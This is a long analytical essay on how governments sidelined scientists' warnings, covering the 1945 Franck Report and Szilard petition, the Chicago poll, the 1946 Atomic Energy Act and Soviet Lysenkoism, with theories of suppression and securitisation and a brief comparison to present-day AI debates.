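# Scientists' warnings and the national interest: how dissent was sidelined over nuclear, biological and climate policy, and what it suggests for AI

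## What counts as sidelined dissent, and how to test the claim

Since 1945 scientists have repeatedly warned governments about technologies and industries that those governments treated as security or economic priorities. Physicists objected to the use of the atomic bomb and later to the hydrogen bomb, biologists to herbicides and germ weapons, and climate scientists to the burning of fossil fuels. AI researchers now raise comparable objections to the race to build ever more capable systems. Some of these scientists changed policy, but others lost the argument and were punished or ignored. Officials withheld their reports, dropped them from advisory bodies, or withdrew the security clearances (official permission to see classified information) their work depended on.

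The general claim drawn from such stories is that once a government ties a technology to the national interest, it stops listening to scientists who warn about that technology. The claim is both that governments ignore the warnings and that the national interest is the reason. The first part could be true without the second. Governments also ignore scientists on many subjects that involve no rival power, so a series of ignored warnings does not by itself show that the national interest was the reason.

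### A pattern drawn from two newspapers

In January 2025 a researcher who studies public narratives about catastrophic risk posted a short, preliminary comparison of the American nuclear debate of 1945 to 1962 with the present debate on AI, using evidence from The New York Times and The Washington Post. In the autumn of 1945 both papers ran editorials in favour of international control of the bomb, and in 1946 both backed the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. By 1947 the Times was printing arguments for American nuclear superiority. After the first Soviet test, in 1949, the Post took an arms race for granted and supported the hydrogen bomb. Reports on weapons tests gave significant space to scientists' worries in 1946, but by the mid-1950s they dealt mostly with technical achievements and military significance. The researcher concluded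 that dissenting scientists lose their place in public debate as a technology becomes bound up with national interests, and that AI was partway through the same change.

This is thin support for a general rule. It covers one technology, in one country, through two newspapers. The researcher gives no sampling method and no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many articles quoted a worried scientist in 1946 or in 1955. The notes list three pieces for the Post's shift, printed between September 1949 and February 1950.

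The same clippings could have other explanations. An editor who changed position because the Soviet Union now had the bomb was responding to evidence. The newspapers may also have followed the government throughout. In 1946 the Baruch Plan was official policy, so many of the scientists and the American government wanted roughly the same thing. If the newspapers were following the government even then, they never gave the scientists an independent hearing, and the later coverage doesn't show that the scientists lost one.

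The larger literature on nuclear lessons for AI does not fill the gap. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. How governments treated the scientists who objected is not one of the four. Hatz also collects the standard objections to the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, and private actors do much of the research. She answers that we can learn from the differences as well as the similarities. That seems right, but the role of private actors matters a good deal here. A government can revoke a weapons physicist's clearance, but it has no such direct hold over most of the people who build frontier AI (the most capable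 general-purpose models at a given time), because they work for companies. A pattern found only in nuclear history might therefore be a result of the clearance system and not carry over to AI.

### Dissent from policy and dissent from consensus

The word "dissent" covers two rather different activities. Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, uses it for any challenge to an established idea, practice or policy. Such a broad definition makes it hard to judge whether a dissenter deserved a better hearing.

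Dissent from policy is a scientist's objection to what a government or employer does with a technology, whether or not other scientists share it. In the Franck Report of June 1945, atomic scientists in Chicago argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan without disputing anyone's physics. Dissent from consensus is disagreement with what most specialists in a field believe. Doctors used to think that stress caused ulcers. Martin recounts that when two scientists proposed a bacterial infection instead, their colleagues ignored or rejected the idea for years. The two eventually won a Nobel Prize.

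A count of expert opinion is some evidence against someone who dissents from the scientific consensus, but it may be no evidence against someone who dissents from policy, because that person may hold the majority view. In climate science, the two kinds of dissenter oppose each other. Scientists who press for emissions cuts dissent from policy while stating the consensus, and climate sceptics dissent from the consensus with the fossil fuel industry behind them. A dissenter is therefore not always the weaker party. Some cases are mixed, because specialists had no settled view when the warning came.

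### What can happen to a warning

Marginalisation means any treatment that keeps decision-makers from weighing a warning on its merits. It comes in degrees:

1. Someone fails to pass the warning on.
2. Decision-makers hear the warning and overrule it.
3. They exclude its author from later decisions.
4. They punish the author, for example with dismissal, loss of funds or loss of clearance.

The scale runs from mild to severe in its effect on the scientist. The order can be the reverse for the quality of the decision, because a minister who never sees a memo cannot weigh it, while one who punishes its author has usually read it. The second step is also ambiguous, because a scientist whose argument was heard and rejected has been marginalised only if the hearing was a formality.

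Suppression is deliberate action against a warning or its author because of the warning's content. A clerk who mislays a report marginalises it without suppressing it. The sociologist of science Brian Martin has done the most to make suppression a subject of study. In *Critics of pesticides* (1996), he looks for speech that threatens the interests of a powerful group and an attempt by that group's supporters to stop the speech or attack the speaker. He prefers this to the idea of whistleblowing, which in its narrow sense requires the dissenter to be correct and to have pure motives. Because suppression concerns the reaction to a warning, one can establish it without first deciding who was right.

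Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, describes the steps that lead to dissent. A scientist first makes a claim that goes against a dominant view. If colleagues neither accept nor ignore the claim, it meets "impedance", meaning efforts to reduce its credibility or its author's. The scientist may then drop the claim or fight for it, and Delborne calls only the fight dissent. Suppression is impedance that breaks the accepted rules of scientific conduct. It can affect ideas (as when a funder declines to open a line of research), data, a scientist's reputation or post, or a whole field.

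Martin offers three signs that an outsider can use to recognise sidelined dissent. The trouble starts soon after the scientist speaks out, the scientist fares worse than peers with a similar record (which he calls the double standard test), and other critics in the same field have met similar treatment.

His main example shows that even a well-documented case can leave room for argument about motive. Melvin Reuber, a pathologist at a federal cancer laboratory in Maryland, diagnosed malignant tumours in rodents where industry scientists saw benign ones, and his studies helped to get several pesticides banned. In 1980 his director rated him outstanding. In March 1981, after a California state toxicologist complained about the effect of Reuber's work on the state's pesticide programme, the same director issued a harsh reprimand. Within weeks a trade newsletter had printed nearly all of it and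 Reuber had resigned. The abrupt reversal looks like suppression, but Reuber admitted that he had skipped the laboratory's internal review because he expected a hostile one. A jury awarded him $875,000 against the newsletter, but he lost on appeal.

### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

Martin and Delborne describe what powerful groups do to critics. Securitisation theory describes a step that may come earlier, when a government removes an issue from ordinary debate by presenting it as a threat to the nation's survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory in the 1990s. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. By calling a development a security problem, an official claims a special right to use whatever means will block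 it.

Critical Legal Thinking's explainer *Key Concept* (2025) lists the parts of securitisation: a speaker with authority, something whose survival is at stake (often the state), a threat to it, emergency measures, and an audience. The speaker's attempt is only a "securitising move" until the relevant public or elite accepts the claim. The explainer's example is terrorism, which has been used to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, while traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year, have not.

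Applying the theory to scientists' dissent is an inference, because the theory is not about scientists. If officials no longer have to answer objections on an issue, they can ignore a technical objection, and the person raising it can seem indifferent to the nation's survival. Wæver compares pressing a ruling elite for change it doesn't want to playing a game whose rules the opponent can change at any time.

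The idea of securitisation has two limits. First, a securitised threat may be real, as the Soviet Union's bomb was. Second, dissenters also make securitising moves, so both sides of a dispute between a state and its scientists can be claiming an emergency. A physicist who tells a president that a weapon could end civilisation is claiming that survival is at stake, and some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to treat climate change as an emergency for the same reason.

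### Candidate explanations and their rivals

Securitisation does not explain how a change in the political rules affects an individual scientist's warning, but six mechanisms might. A closed channel lets a warning reach decision-makers only through people committed to the programme. A loyalty test treats a technical or moral objection as evidence about the objector's allegiance. Sponsor dependence arises when the people who study a risk rely for money or employment on the body that promotes the technology. Martin found, for example, that manufacturers' own scientists and consultants did much of the research on pesticides. One-sided secrecy lets favourable claims circulate while the corrections stay classified. The race argument is that a rival will build the technology anyway, so delay is more dangerous than the harm in question. Self-censorship occurs when scientists stay silent because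 they expect to be penalised or ignored.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three premises in the version of the race argument now used against AI regulation: that extra speed brings a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that racing ahead without them leaves the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks all three are false. Whether or not he is right, experts can test them, and the argument shuts out dissent only where officials treat the matter as too urgent to examine the premises.

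There is some direct evidence of self-censorship. Delborne cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty scientists caught up in a political attack on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Afterwards, half of them removed controversial words from their grant proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics. Because these scientists were already under attack, the figures do not apply to those who only watched.

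One rival explanation is that officials weighed the warning and fairly rejected it. A physicist can estimate what a bomb will do to a city, but needs more than physics to judge whether using it will shorten a war or what an enemy will conclude from restraint. A leader who listens and then decides otherwise has not sidelined anyone. Evidence for this explanation would be a record in which officials state the objection accurately and answer it.

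The warning may also have been wrong. Delborne insists that some contrarian claims deserve resistance, such as the denial that condoms help prevent the spread of HIV. Unfair treatment does not show that a dissenter was right. Sociologists who studied parapsychology in the 1970s found that its researchers faced double standards over publication and funding, but that is no reason to believe in telepathy. It may even be sensible to require stronger evidence for a claim that would overturn much of what is already accepted.

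The last rival explanation is selection, since we may remember only the dissenters who were vindicated. Suppose that officials receive 100 sound warnings and act on 80. The 20 they ignore end in visible harm, and people write books about them. The other 80 leave little to see, and some will look like false alarms in hindsight because someone listened. A historian who worked only from the books would conclude that officials ignored sound warnings every time. Selection also biases the record in the other direction, because a memo that was never circulated, or that its author never dared to write, leaves hardly any trace. Martin concedes that "no controlled, systematic studies" exist to show whether Reuber's treatment was typical. A collection of cases can therefore show that a mechanism exists and how it operates, but it can hardly show how common it is. It is more informative when it includes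 dissenters who won and dissenters who were mistaken, because a supposed cause of failure that is just as common among the winners explains very little.

### When dissent itself does harm

All of this assumes that a warning deserves a hearing unless someone shows otherwise. Philosophers of science have debated that assumption, mostly in relation to industry-funded doubt. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, identify two ways in which dissent can impede knowledge. Dissenters can force scientists to answer the same bad objections over and over. They can also cause self-censorship by creating an atmosphere in which scientists fear to take up certain topics or to state conclusions as strongly as the evidence allows.

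Biddle and Leuschner decline to use bad motives as the test. Motives are hard to establish, some people who spread bad arguments sincerely believe them, and scientists who want fame or money often do good work. They build instead on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Take the hypothesis that a chemical is harmful. Accepting it wrongly hurts the manufacturer (a producer risk), and rejecting it wrongly hurts the people exposed (a public risk). Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental, on their account, if four conditions hold together:

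1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards of the field.
3. The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different parties.

Their clearest example is bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with ill effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen.

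These conditions fit dissent that reassures. A scientist who warns against a technology instead risks a false alarm to avoid missing a danger, and so does not meet the third condition, however poor the work. Biddle and Leuschner offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a mistaken alarm needs some other test. National security also makes the fourth condition harder to apply. If a country gives up a weapon because of a false alarm while its rival goes ahead, this harms the public as well as the weapon's makers, which gives the race argument much of its force.

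Other philosophers doubt that any such list will work. Le Bihan and Amadi, in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, attribute the harm to skewed science combined with effective public dissemination. By that standard, a warning that never left a classified file would not count as harmful. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann go further and call the targeting of dissent as an obstacle to policy "both misguided and dangerous". In their later book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, they argue that the usual criteria are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, summarises their case as being that every criterion either allows some bad dissent or excludes some good dissent, and that even a perfect criterion would not show how to respond. They would rather address the public distrust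 that leads people to listen to bad dissent.

Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous, and Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, defends at least exposing manufactured doubt. Such exposure seems a reasonable minimum for dissent from consensus. The worry about criteria is stronger for dissent from policy, because the body applying them may also run the programme being criticised. Elliott's argument that many hard disputes are fundamentally about values, and that it helps to say so openly, fits these cases better. For example, two physicists can agree on what a weapon does but disagree about which mistake they would rather risk.

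Each case needs separate answers to four questions. What did the scientists warn of? What did officials or employers do with the warning? How did they do it? Was the warning right, judged first by the evidence available at the time and then by what happened later?

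## The atomic scientists' warnings, 1945 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of a warning from scientists. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, urging President Roosevelt to take up atomic energy, which German scientists were already working on. Six years later Szilard and some of his colleagues tried to stop the government from dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. They failed, but officials kept most of the documents, so historians can follow the objections almost day by day.

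### How the project handled knowledge and opinion

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, spread the work over several sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the "Met Lab") worked on reactors and plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced nuclear material, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Under Groves's rule of compartmentalisation, workers learned only what their own jobs required. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that, as a side effect, many employees did not know they were building a bomb and so could not object to its use.

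Scientists who did know had one approved route to the government. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members were officials and senior science administrators, and it took technical advice from a Scientific Panel of four physicists with leading roles in the project: Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab in Chicago, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. An objection from Chicago therefore went up through Compton or the Army to a committee that relied on Compton and three of his peers for scientific advice. This was a closed channel, although a manager committed to a programme can still pass on an objection honestly.

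### The supposed race with Germany

Many of these scientists had joined mainly because they feared a German bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since fission had been discovered in Germany, but it turned out to be mistaken, as the German leadership decided against an all-out programme in 1942.

Groves learned well before most of his staff that Germany was not competing to build the bomb. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, the biographer Stan Norris dates Groves's certainty to late November or early December 1944, after an Allied intelligence mission had found conclusive proof. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. How far it spread is unclear, but the Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the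 war in Europe. They seem to have gone on racing Germany for about five months after Groves knew there was no race.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did find out, and he left in December 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed for about nine months after that, so the news about Germany more likely prompted him to leave, and he gave it as his reason in later interviews.

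Conscience may not fully explain Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British pushed him out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit a Communist colleague in Paris, and the head of the British team had an interest in removing members who were not British. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. He did not publish his account until 1985, so his departure could not have served as a warning in 1945.

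### The Franck Report, argument by argument

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to the Met Lab, and seven scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck began writing a reply. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues made three main arguments.

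The committee thought secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission, and Soviet scientists had understood the implications by 1940. The United States could not control all the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than a rival would not keep the country safe either, since an attacker who struck first could wreck its major cities at once. The committee guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

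The committee next argued that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of preventing one. Other countries would be unlikely to trust a nation that proposed to ban such a weapon after secretly building it and suddenly using it. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States stockpiled but did not use, and whose use the public opposed even if it would shorten the war.

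Franck's group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. They said it could still be dropped on Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion agreed.

In another passage, quoted less often, the committee wrote that if international control looked hopeless, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because every year of delay would lengthen its lead before rivals joined the arms race in earnest. Franck and his colleagues were disputing what the national interest required. Accounts that describe the episode as a conflict between conscience and security leave out this part of their case.

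The committee's forecast about secrecy was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while Groves had expected it to take twenty, according to Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*. Spies helped a great deal. The physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied the exact dimensions of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet device was a copy of it. The committee had not predicted this, though espionage is one way secrecy fails. The claim about surprise use is much harder to judge. An arms race followed, but Soviet intelligence had known about the Allied work for years, so Stalin already knew before Hiroshima that a bomb was coming.

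### What happened to the report in Washington

Some of these warnings reached senior officials before Franck's committee existed. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes a September 1944 memorandum in which two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told Stimson about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. On 25 April 1945, Stimson warned President Truman that the American monopoly would not last and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation.

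On 31 May, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, Lawrence suggested a demonstration, and members of the Interim Committee and their advisers discussed it over lunch. They turned it down because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. The committee preferred to hit a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

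Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note urging Stimson to study it, but wrote that Franck and his colleagues had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that they had not considered that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no proper warning of what the next one would bring.

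Four days later, the Scientific Panel acknowledged in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would prejudice later negotiations. Others stressed the chance to save American lives and thought that use would improve the international outlook. The Panel was closer to the second view. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

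The Panel stated the Chicago objection accurately, if briefly. But von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the Panel answered a different question. Franck's group had wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to prevent an arms race, whereas the Panel asked whether showing it to the Japanese would end the war.

The Panel's answer is open to argument even on its own question. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider two possible demonstrations. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have been brightest about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of that brightness by about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it. It would also have left no damage to inspect. An explosion over forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left a circle of burned and flattened trees 3 kilometres across. They think the forest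 explosion might possibly have influenced the Japanese government as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

The Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June, but it accepted one idea that many of the scientists shared and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming Potsdam conference. On 26 June, some six weeks before Hiroshima, Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, sent him a summary of the Franck committee's basic arguments. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report itself. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, knew none of this. He later described feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because nobody in Washington ever replied.

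### The Szilard petition

That spring, Szilard had taken a memorandum directly to James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, who refused to show it to Truman. In early July he began circulating a petition. An early version opposed any use of the bomb against Japan, but he softened it after colleagues objected to the wording. In the version dated 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and his co-signers conceded that atomic attacks might be effective in war. They asked Truman not to authorise them unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

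Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young researcher, later searched the archive and found at least 67 names on a separate Oak Ridge text that called for a demonstration. Adding 18 more from a draft of 13 July, he put the total at about 150 in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. More people might have signed, but the Army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed how close the bomb was to being ready. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller decided against circulating it after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. The month before, Oppenheimer had signed the Panel's recommendation, which also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems.

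Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and the papers then moved slowly:

- On 19 July he gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's daily running.
- On 25 July Nichols sent it to Groves. The Army finalised the order to bomb Japan on the same day.
- On 1 August Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office, where Harrison put it in the secret file.

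Truman was abroad and never saw the petition. Accounts differ on whether Stimson was back in Washington. Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the President "with the proper comments", partly because this would help keep the scientists' political activity inside approved channels. An official memorandum of May 1946 gave the reasons for not sending them, which were that the proper authorities had already settled the matter and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But the Panel had reported a month before the scientists signed, and it had rejected the demonstration that many of the signers wanted.

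According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, Groves also wrote to Churchill's science adviser while the petition was circulating, hoping to learn that Szilard had revealed secrets at a 1943 meeting. That would have allowed a charge under the Espionage Act, but he found nothing usable. After the war, somebody drew up lists that marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who archives these papers, infers that the lists were used for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers stayed in weapons work, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want to continue.

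The Army also controlled what the public learned. When Szilard tried to release the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer explained in a letter that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947, quoting the Panel's opinion but leaving out the petition. This was a clear case of one-sided secrecy, although the Franck Report did appear with cuts in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that several of the cuts had no technical justification. One line the censors removed expressed the fear that other nations would come to see America as a new Germany.

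### What the other scientists thought

The scientists were less united against the generals than the petition might suggest. In July 1945, at Compton's request, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled part of the Met Lab. He reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he covered (Daniels 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
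|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
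| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the top two rows and wrote in his memoirs that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* added the two largest groups, which both wanted a demonstration before full use, and reported 72 per cent for a demonstration. Both sums include the same 69 people, and nobody told them whether a "military demonstration in Japan" meant an attack on a base, a town or an empty hillside. The poll does show that only 13 per cent opposed any military use in that war, and that only 15 per cent wanted to leave the method entirely to military judgement. Chicago was the most vocal site, so even these figures may not represent the project as a whole.

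### Would a better channel have changed the decision?

Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, writes that the bombings might have been prevented if the administration had heeded the Franck Report. That is nearly true by definition. It is harder to say whether the administration would have heeded the report if the scientists had had an open channel to it.

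Several historians think the scientists would not have changed the decision to use the bomb even with better access to officials. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use it, and that by 1945 the project's momentum was too great to stop. Robert S. Norris calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans". Ralph Bard's case supports their view. As Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, he had the access that Szilard lacked. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. Harrison forwarded his memorandum to Stimson the next day, but the plan did not change.

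Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin believe that Truman had a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, so advice could have mattered more. But their work also suggests why the Franck committee's advice might have failed. Alperovitz holds that officials valued the bomb for the leverage it would give them over Moscow. Sherwin observes that the committee and Truman's circle both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviets, but drew opposite conclusions from this. If so, a clearer statement of the committee's argument would have stressed an effect that some officials already saw as an advantage of the bomb.

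The best argument for a better channel is that Truman may have misunderstood the target. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that it would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Contrary to most scholars, Wellerstein interprets this as a sincere mistake in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. On 10 August, after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. If he had misunderstood the target, a petition about attacks on cities could have informed him. However, Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. This seems to conflict with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, which holds that nobody ever told him of the option.

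The closed channel explains why Truman did not see the petition, but it probably does not explain why his advisers chose to bomb a city without warning. They had discussed the alternative before Franck's committee began writing its report. Telling the Chicago scientists sooner that Germany had no bomb might have made more difference than delivering their petition faster. If they had learned this in December 1944, they could have raised their objections months before the Interim Committee met.

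### The partial victory of 1946

Once the war ended, the scientists had other ways to be heard. The War Department wanted a law to govern postwar atomic energy, and two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, attended the Interim Committee (1945) as early as 19 July, three days after the first atomic test. The resulting May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have allowed serving officers to run the new atomic agency and set severe penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first.

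Many junior scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, lobbied members of Congress and wrote for the press. Rabinowitch and his colleague John Simpson published an appeal in *Life* in October 1945, and the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The scientists backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge, and Rabinowitch asked the Army to release the Franck Report to help this campaign. The May-Johnson bill failed, and in August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon bill as the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

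Groves still ran the project, but the scientists could now go around him because the bomb was public knowledge, the war was over, and Congress had to vote. The scientists were also asking for less, since a politician could support civilian control without giving up any weapons.

The scientists did not win on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was considering the bill, and Congress tightened the bill's rules on information. The Act created a legal category, "restricted data", which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and stayed so unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Most other military information became secret only when an official decided to classify it.

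The Act also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to look into people who needed access to restricted data. Groves saw this as a way to remove some of the project's staff. In November 1946, as he prepared to hand over the project, he wrote to David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, that he had cleared some people in wartime despite doubts about their "character, associations, and absolute loyalty", because he needed their skills. He now saw no reason to keep them. He named nobody, but Wellerstein thinks he probably meant Szilard, and perhaps even Compton, whom security officers distrusted partly for signing too many petitions. The letter resurfaced eight years later at Oppenheimer's security hearing.

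## Soviet genetics and Soviet physics, 1929 to 1965

Stalin's government rejected genetics as a science, whereas the American officials who sidelined Szilard and Franck never told them that their physics was wrong. The Soviet government banned genetics in 1948, after geneticists had spent years disputing the methods of an agronomist whom Stalin trusted to raise harvests. Officials then planned a meeting on physics like the one that had condemned genetics, but called it off, and physicists later helped to bring genetics back. Many writers attribute the difference to the atomic bomb, which the state could not build without physicists.

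### A food crisis and a quick remedy

The Soviet government at first favoured genetics and expected it to help farmers. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, visited some 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeders. More than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in January 1929, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. That year Vavilov became president of the new Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the Agricultural Academy).

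By then Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), farming then fell into crisis, people went hungry, and officials demanded discoveries that would bring quick results. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered one.

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but a hard frost can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the moistened seed and planting it in spring instead. This treatment, called vernalisation, shortens the plant's development and sometimes allowed it to ripen in places with a short season. Lysenko also claimed that it would greatly raise yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied vernalisation before him without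 seeing larger harvests. Geneticists also knew that the offspring would not inherit the change, because chilling a seed affects only how that plant grows.

The first expert warning was mild. In November 1929 four specialists wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalisation was promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it widely. The government ignored the advice and ordered immediate adoption in 1931. Lysenko rejected statistics, and standard trials did not confirm his claims for his techniques. By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took far too much labour and could do harm, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated.

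Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four to five years. Lysenko promised them in two to three and soon reported successes that Borinskaya and colleagues call imaginary. After a famine killed about six million people in 1932 and 1933, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith. An official who could not judge the science had an obvious reason to prefer the earlier date, and a careful forecaster will lose to one who promises faster results if nobody checks them. Proper testing would have shown that Lysenko's vernalisation was no remedy, though it would not have prevented the famine, which Borinskaya and colleagues attribute to collectivisation, grain seizures, drought and crop failure.

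Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, which suited Stalin as he began his purges. A scientist who asked for better experiments could now look like a saboteur, so a technical dispute became a test of loyalty.

### Vavilov's arrest and the 1948 session

Vavilov lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. In between, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet and that he was trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At the plant institute he had directed, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 lost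 their jobs.

Genetics survived the purges. Universities kept teaching it, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in print until 1948. But another famine after the war killed about two million people, and Lysenko again offered a remedy, promising Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. The Cold War also made the geneticists' foreign supporters a liability, because Stalin now suspected anyone who sided with the former Allies.

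Historians disagree about how close the geneticists came to winning. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win, and note that in October 1947 Stalin had promised him the party's support. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, describes a closer contest, in which the party official who supervised science joined Lysenko's critics in April 1948. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and the official had to recant. In both accounts, the decision depended on Stalin, who edited Lysenko's main speech for the meeting that followed.

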